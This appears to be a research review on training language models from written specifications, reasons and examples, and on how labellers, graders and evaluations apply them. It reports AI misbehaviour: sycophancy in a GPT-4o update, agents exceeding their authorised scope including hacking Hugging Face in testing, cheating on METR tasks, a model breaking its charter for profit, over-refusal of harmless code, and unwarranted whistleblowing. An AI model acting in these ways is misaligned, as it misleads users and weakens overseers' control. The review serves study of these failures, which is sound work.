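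The content of the reasons may explain part of the disagreement. The reason the third constitution gave for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That gives the model a motive to follow the rule but little help in deciding whether credit card fraud counts as serious harm. Similarly, a park keeper who learns that the council banned vehicles to protect its reputation has a reason to enforce the ban but still doesn't know whether to allow a toy car. If he learns that the council wanted peace and quiet, he can make a sensible decision. Li and colleagues' spec explained the values behind each rule, which probably gave the models more help in working out what the rules covered.

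The two studies' results may also differ because they used different models and rules, and because the later one applied direct pressure to break a rule. Khursheed and colleagues also ran the training only once for each constitution, so they might have missed a modest benefit. A better test would give the same rule two reasons of equal length, one that helps decide unclear cases and one that only supplies a motive. If the first reduced policy misuse more, developers would know to write that kind of reason.

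### Rules that nobody demonstrates

Reasons would be most useful if they let a model follow rules it had not seen applied. In the trading-ship experiments, Baines and colleagues wrote a charter with seven clauses and trained models on documents covering all of them. They then trained the models on sample decisions that followed the charter but depended on only five of its clauses. Finally, they tested the models on the other two.

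All the models fully learned the five clauses demonstrated in the examples, even models that had read unrelated text instead of the charter documents, so examples alone were enough for those clauses. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. Both gains are evidence that a model can learn from what it reads about a rule, but few people would trust a model to dispatch ships if it followed a rule only about half the time.

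The documents contained stories of models obeying the two clauses. When the researchers replaced these stories with the same amount of description, the gain shrank in both models, by reported factors of 0.73 and 0.35. These figures could mean the share of the gain lost or the share left, but either way between about a quarter and three-quarters of it remained. The documents still demonstrated the other five clauses, so the models were trained on some examples of following the charter. These results support the weaker form of the examples reading, that models learn less well without examples, and count against the strong form.

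In a second, more discouraging experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They had models read documents about eight of its rules, then trained them on programs that illustrated four of those rules. At every model size, the models followed the other four rules less often after this training than before it. The programs may have taught them that ordinary Python was acceptable wherever no example had shown otherwise.

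These rules are arbitrary, which may be why reading about them had so little effect. A model that has learned to value affordability can work out which hat or train ticket to prefer, but it cannot work out from any value that a line should end with two semicolons. The charter is based on some general egalitarian ideas, but many of its details, such as a limit of three runs a week, are just as hard to derive. Most norms lie somewhere between these extremes. A model could probably work out from the value of honesty that it should not invent a reference, but it could not work out a country's minimum age for buying alcohol.

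### Whether the advantage lasts

The benefit of training on documents about a spec also depends on how many demonstrations follow. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every number of demonstrations. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many demonstrations to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many without reasoning and about ten times as many with it. These ratios don't count the work and compute needed to write the documents and train on them, which may be more than a few thousand demonstrations require.

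The difference nearly disappeared in one case. With the largest set of demonstrations, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment whether or not it had read the documents, provided that the demonstrations included reasoning. Enough examples with reasoning might therefore replace a separate explanation. But both versions of the model made so few mistakes that this test can't show which would do better on a harder one, and the researchers ran the comparison with only one random seed. They also note that documents might add little when a developer uses large amounts of reasoning training, as makers of frontier models do.

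OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, partly supports this worry. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on the stories from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which AI systems choose aligned or misaligned actions. They then trained each copy to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without any safety training. The copies still differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the stories. On more realistic conversations, the aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same in most tests. On tasks with tools, neither was clearly different, on average, from a copy trained without the stories. The stories described choices by fictional systems and did not teach a spec, so the effects of documents like those Li and colleagues used might last better.

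How a model is later trained can matter even when that training doesn't contradict the documents. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, models were trained on decisions where the most profitable choice also followed the charter. After learning from demonstrations, a model that had read the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a comparison model when the charter and profit conflicted. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only eight points. A version that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the most profitable ship.

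### A trial on Gemini

Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. They used a short list of positive traits to produce documents, including blog posts and emails, about a world in which Gemini had those traits, and conversations in which the assistant displayed them. Another Gemini model wrote the conversations from the relevant part of the list, so even these examples were based on a written description. The researchers removed the list before training.

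The tests included a version of the email-agent scenario, a role-play in which the model acted as a therapist to a client with delusions, and five-turn exchanges in which an auditor tried to provoke a violation. The training conversations improved the results on all four sets of tests. The documents improved most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations. They were also much better than the conversations at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about its values. But early models trained on the documents could name the traits without reliably acting on them, and the researchers spent weeks getting the documents to work at all.

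The researchers also tried pairing each good reply with a rejected one, written without the trait list. This occasionally improved the results a little, but not consistently, and it made training harder to keep stable. Rejected replies ought to help by showing a learner where the acceptable range ends, which good replies alone don't show. The researchers had checked that the rejected replies did not closely match the trait, but a reply can lack a good trait without being clearly bad. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what clearly bad examples can add.

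To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the researchers gave it many unclear requests followed by sensible questions. Although each example was reasonable, the model began asking for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?", because it had seen too few clear requests to learn when not to ask. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that a trait list works better when it also explains how to balance the traits and when to set them aside. They also found it useful to mix in ordinary conversations, which contain many requests where none of the traits is relevant.

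### From verdicts back to principles

Researchers can also start with verdicts and infer the principles behind them, the reverse of the approach described so far. In 2024, Arduin Findeis and colleagues proposed a method for this called Inverse Constitutional AI. A language model reads pairs of replies, along with people's choices between them, and suggests principles that might explain the choices. The method groups similar suggestions, tests them against the data and keeps those that best match people's choices. The result is a short constitution, which a model can then use to judge the original pairs.

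The measure of success is the share of the original choices that the model reproduces, and random guessing would reproduce half. Principles can't always reproduce every choice, because people disagree. If three raters compare every pair and split two to one each time, no consistent set of principles can match more than two-thirds of their choices, however well it describes what most of them want. A score therefore means little without knowing roughly how often the raters agreed.

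A high score also doesn't show that the principle is the one people had in mind. In the invented flattery example, the "false praise" team's labels produced 16 comparisons, in which replies 2 and 6 each lost to the other eight.

| Principle derived from the labels | Choices reproduced | Choices reversed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid false praise | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid superlatives | 16 | 0 | 0 |
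| Avoid praise nobody asked for | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the model guesses when a principle doesn't settle a choice, the third principle recovers about eight of the 16 choices, which is no better than chance, so the method could safely discard it. The first and second principles both recover all 16, so the results give no reason to prefer one to the other. A developer who read "avoid superlatives" might notice that this was not what she meant, but she would find the mistake much harder to see in a preference model, which gives her only scores.

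Reasons can also help here. Grounded Constitutional AI, a method from 2026, draws on the reasons people state for their judgements. If a rater had written that she rejected reply 2 because the poem was weak, "avoid superlatives" would no longer explain her choice as well as "avoid false praise" does. Her reason would have given the developer information that none of the 16 comparisons could. Her reason may still be incomplete or mistaken, since people can recognise flattery without being able to say how.

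The Gemini researchers also worked from examples to descriptions, but they did so to find habits they had taught the model by accident. They had a language model read batches of training conversations and list recurring patterns, then merged the lists and counted how often each pattern appeared. In one common pattern, the reply opened by validating the user's feelings. The researchers suspected that this encouraged the model to accept delusions, so they removed the conversations that contained it and retrained the model. The share of replies with such openings fell from 26% to 20%, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as before. The description was accurate and the model had learned the habit at least partly from the examples, but the habit was not what made it agree with deluded users.

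## The record of human labelling, published specifications and deployed models

Developers who train on human judgements need many people to label replies consistently. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much written instructions help. They divided 60 people at random into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group judged whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The other two judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one using a short definition and the other using detailed guidelines.

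| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, like the measure in the schoolteacher study, but works for more than two raters. If P is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C). For the people giving their own view, the figures imply a C of about 67%, as would happen if four-fifths of the labels were the same. Agreement of 74% is therefore only slightly better than chance.

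The short definition made no measurable difference. The people who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those who had none, so they were probably still applying their own views. This counts against the strong definition reading, because 40 people labelled the posts with little or no definition. It supports the weaker one, since only the group with detailed guidelines agreed well enough to train a model on a single idea of hate speech. The experiment doesn't show which part of the guidelines helped. Röttger and colleagues recommend including explanations and illustrative examples, and either could matter more than the definition.

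### What a single definition leaves out

High agreement among annotators shows that they applied the same rule, but the rule may still be wrong. Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which every annotator is meant to apply the same belief, from descriptive labelling, which records what each annotator believes. They cite findings that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. Prescriptive guidelines remove much of this variation from the labels, but the model's users will still disagree about what is toxic.

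A majority vote also hides disagreement, because a post that 11 of 20 people call hateful gets the same label as one that all 20 call hateful. But a company that moderates posts needs one policy, and written guidelines at least let outsiders see which belief it chose and dispute it. Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets whose creators never decided between the two approaches, because the labels then neither follow a rule nor represent a range of opinion.

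Some behaviours need much less definition than others. A study of eight countries found that opinions about the harm of sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful.

### How an abstract aim becomes an instruction

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, apply this distinction to training language models. They compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term that people with different aims can all support because nobody has fixed what it refers to. "Alignment" can stay vague in a mission statement, but a developer who hires annotators has to tell them what to look for.

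The developer then decides whether to ask about something broad, such as which reply is better, or about specific traits. She also decides whether to define her terms or leave annotators to interpret them. In its early work with crowd workers, Anthropic named helpfulness and harmlessness but left both undefined. Some research on summaries asked broadly for good summaries but described a good summary in detail. One set of guidelines included a preference for the present tense, which annotators could not have deduced from the word "good".

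Kirk and colleagues describe a Google project that defined safety using objectives derived from the company's own AI principles. Deciding which values a model should have is therefore partly a matter of deciding whose values to use. Precise wording doesn't always produce agreement. Another project carefully defined coherence, informativeness, safety and engagingness, but agreement among its annotators was still poor.

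Broad questions are useful for catching behaviours nobody has anticipated, because an annotator asked only which reply is better can mark down a fault that no guideline mentions. But her choice doesn't record what the fault was, and she may judge the replies by something superficial such as length.

### Definitions, reasons and cases in two specs

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) announced that the spec would serve partly as guidelines for researchers and trainers working on human feedback. The spec illustrated its rule on illegal activity with two requests about shoplifting. The model should refuse to give tips on getting away with it, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. Much of the information is the same, so a trainer who read only the rule might have refused both. OpenAI conceded that a shoplifter could misuse the second answer.

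Later versions combine several ways of conveying a norm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes firm rules, lists of considerations to balance, and short examples that usually pair a compliant reply with a violation. It calls "be honest" a good value but not a complete decision procedure. OpenAI wants the examples to fall near difficult boundaries, and says the Spec is written mainly for people rather than for the model.

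The version of 29 October 2026 gives reasons more prominence. OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company did this to explain why the model should act as it does, and also removed most of the detailed guidance on style.

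Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies on reasons much more than OpenAI's spec does and contains far fewer worked exchanges. In it, Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains what it cares about and trusts the model to apply that. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference.

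### What each text settles about authorised scope

Both documents address an agent that does more than people have authorised. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires the user and the assistant to share a "scope of autonomy", which defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI's reason is that misunderstandings can be costly. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London and, before booking anything, the assistant proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours.

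Anthropic's constitution lists staying within what one has been asked and authorised to do as one standard of a conscientious professional. It notes that mistakes can spread further when a model works autonomously, and that pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. It also warns that a model facing an obstacle, such as a failed test or a refused permission, may use motivated reasoning to conclude that a safeguard doesn't apply.

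| Situation | OpenAI's spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| An unauthorised step would help the user | Never take it without approval | Stay within scope and raise the matter |
| The task can't be done within the limits | Say so and ask for a wider scope | Say so rather than get round a safeguard |
| The situation looks like a test | Treat side effects as real unless told otherwise | Be very careful before deciding that it isn't real |
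| Nobody has stated the limits | Infer them from the product or agree them with the user | Judge what the people in charge would want |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's texts differ most in form. OpenAI's spec recommends recording the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the deadline, all limits that another program could check. The reasons Anthropic gives may be more useful where nobody thought to write down a limit.

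Neither text removes the need for judgement. Suppose a coding agent has permission to read a folder and finds a password there that would let it finish its task. OpenAI's spec prohibits hacking without explicit authorisation, but the agent still has to decide whether using the password counts as hacking. Under Anthropic's text, it would have to consider whether its employers would object. Both approaches probably lead the agent to ask, which is the right answer, but only if it notices that it might need permission. OpenAI's passage on the limits of explicit rules lists respecting scopes of autonomy among the dispositions that matter more as systems become autonomous.

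Worked cases help most when the answer isn't already obvious. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one from the October 2026 version of the spec, in which a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit failure and ask whether the user will pay. The case shows that "by any means" doesn't authorise fraud, but the spec's honesty rules would already have ruled out the lie. This supports thezvi's criticism that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

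### Looking for gaps with invented requests

Zhang and colleagues searched for difficult cases on a large scale. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found Claude models expressing in real conversations. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three models write requests in which a reply would have to trade one value off against the other.
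2. They added variants in which the user already leaned towards one side. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus, which was also one of the twelve, wrote a range of possible replies, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6). The researchers used this range to score all twelve answers.

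One user asks a model for a paragraph promising that moving a company's systems to the cloud will halve its IT costs. He is presenting to the board in half an hour and wants no caveats. The model has to choose between following his instructions and protecting the business.

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and taking the larger. They counted 1.5 or above as high. If six models scored 5 and six scored 2, for example, the standard deviation would be 1.5, because every score would be 1.5 away from the average of 3.5. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

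Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things, so the researchers tested OpenAI's spec using five OpenAI models. Three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked the models' replies against the spec's full text. A reply failed if the majority did not find it compliant.

| Requests | All five replies pass | All five replies fail |
|---|---|---|
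| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five very different replies all break a spec, the spec is probably at fault. They found that in some cases, answering a risky but possibly legitimate question would breach a safety rule, while refusing would breach the instruction to assume good intentions. The October 2025 version resolves some of these conflicts by telling the model to default to inaction when two rules at the highest level conflict. This makes the text more consistent, but a researcher's legitimate question may go unanswered.

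The requests where all five replies passed are harder to interpret. In one case, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect herself. The researchers say the spec lacks the detail needed to rate the more helpful refusals higher. A developer might answer that a spec should define what is unacceptable and needn't rank everything else.

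### When the graders disagree

The three graders disagreed about what the spec meant. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two graders agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and the kappa across all three was 0.42. This is well below the 0.78 people reached with detailed guidelines on hate speech, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because many of the requests here were chosen for being divisive.

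One reply gave a parent a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The grader o3 accepted it because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. The spec called for accuracy, but the graders had to decide for themselves whether an omission could make a reply inaccurate. No grader was the strictest on every kind of request, so a developer could not correct for their differences just by adjusting the pass mark.

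These results show where a spec is unclear, but they don't measure how often users encounter the problem. The researchers wrote the requests to create conflicts, which ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, seldom do. Two models can also disagree about a clear rule if one has learned it badly. The researchers read the graders' disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than mistakes, which is better evidence that the text was ambiguous than disagreement between models.

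### Sycophancy in the GPT-4o update

A spec can name a behaviour clearly and still fail to prevent it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's expanded spec addressed sycophancy, and that OpenAI wanted models to be a firm sounding board instead of handing out praise. On 25 April, the company released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later.

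OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, that the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

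A thumbs-up is a label with no description. A user may press it because an answer is correct, funny or full of praise for her business plan. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had added a broad, undefined question to a training process that was supposed to follow a detailed spec.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The standard evaluations looked good, and trials with a small number of users suggested that people liked the update. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among the checks it used to approve a release, and it released the model despite the testers' unease.

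The testers recognised a problem without defining it. The company already had a definition that might have helped them describe it, but it lacked a test that connected the definition to what they had noticed. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had announced in February that the company was publishing prompts for evaluating models against the spec, but the existence of these prompts did not mean that a model had to pass them.

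Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even without perfect measurements. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing, and to let some users try models early. This hands-on testing matters because a sycophancy test depends on what its designers mean by the word. Ye and colleagues found that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least sycophantic on another. A test of whether GPT-4o abandoned correct answers under pressure might not have detected that it was encouraging someone's anger.

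### Scope as a known failing

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI had named this failing 11 months earlier, in its October 2025 spec. The spec has a section headed "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy", which it gives the highest level of authority. The model must keep to the agreed scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest, and must make sure that any agents it delegates to do the same. In March 2026, the company released a small set of test scenarios covering as many of the spec's statements as possible.

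A few examples for each rule can reveal a misunderstanding, but they measure reliability poorly. A model that respects its limits in 98% of tasks has about a 90% chance of passing five independent tests (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), but it will exceed its limits about 20 times in a thousand tasks. A developer needs long and varied trials to find a failure like this, and the reported internal tests did find one before release.

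OpenAI's 2025 spec prohibited hacking unless the model's instructions explicitly authorised it, and directed models to treat side effects as real even in what seemed to be a simulation or a test. This definition was not enough to prevent a failure that OpenAI later disclosed, in which an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* connects the October 2026 revision of the spec with the scrutiny that followed the disclosure.

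The revised text describes more ways a model might exceed its authority. It tells the model not to get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, and adds a section on supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown. But OpenAI moved the general rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. thezvi regrets the change, but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference given what users could already authorise. The requirement to treat side effects as real during a suspected test stayed at the highest level. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

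### When cheating counts as success

How evaluators classify a behaviour can also change what they conclude about a model's abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks.

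| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours |

The model and its work are the same in every row, but the highest figure is about 24 times the lowest.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It completes three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it would be below 50 hours in the first case, exactly 50 in the second and above 50 in the third.

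The three ways of scoring runs in which a model cheats measure different things. Counting them as failures suits an employer who wants to know how much work the model will do as instructed. Discarding them estimates performance on the tasks the model attempted honestly, but if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, this removes many of its likely failures and overstates its ability. Counting them as successes measures how often the model satisfies the scoring program, which may interest someone worried about what it would do to reach a goal.

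METR didn't regard the results as robust and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger numbers are poor estimates of what the model can do. They are still good evidence that evaluators have to decide what counts as cheating, and what to do about it, before they can report a result. Evaluators who agreed on what the model had done could still report different figures if they disagreed about whether it may use a bug in the testing software.

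### Behaviours noticed before anyone defined them

Automated tools can find unwanted behaviour that their users didn't describe in advance. Zhang and colleagues selected requests where models disagreed and then read the replies on sensitive topics. One user had asked for code that used Rust's "unsafe" feature, which is an ordinary part of the language. Some larger models refused, apparently treating it as a security risk, while smaller ones correctly treated it as harmless. The researchers didn't have to list this fault before the search, but they had chosen cybersecurity as a topic to examine, and they needed a general idea of what counts as an unnecessary refusal in order to recognise one.

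Anthropic's Petri, an auditing tool released in October 2025, is more systematic. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, one model plays the people and tools in it, and another scores the conversation on a list of qualities. While running Petri on a broad set of situations, the researchers noticed several models trying to report apparent wrongdoing by their employers. They then studied this behaviour separately and found that models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets. Petri could expose the behaviour before anyone had worked out which cases were objectionable, but to compare models, the researchers had to specify how serious the conduct was and how much freedom the model had.

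This process resembles reflective equilibrium, in which people revise a principle when a case doesn't fit it. OpenAI lists confusing cases, patterns found in testing and public complaints among the usual reasons for changing its spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the spec with the views of more than 1,000 people from around the world. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed the text in response to some of the disagreements.

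Developing definitions from cases takes time, and it matters who encounters the cases first. GPT-4o's testers had doubts before the public used it, when OpenAI could still have delayed the release with little disruption. Over the following three days, users received bad advice, which provided much clearer evidence.
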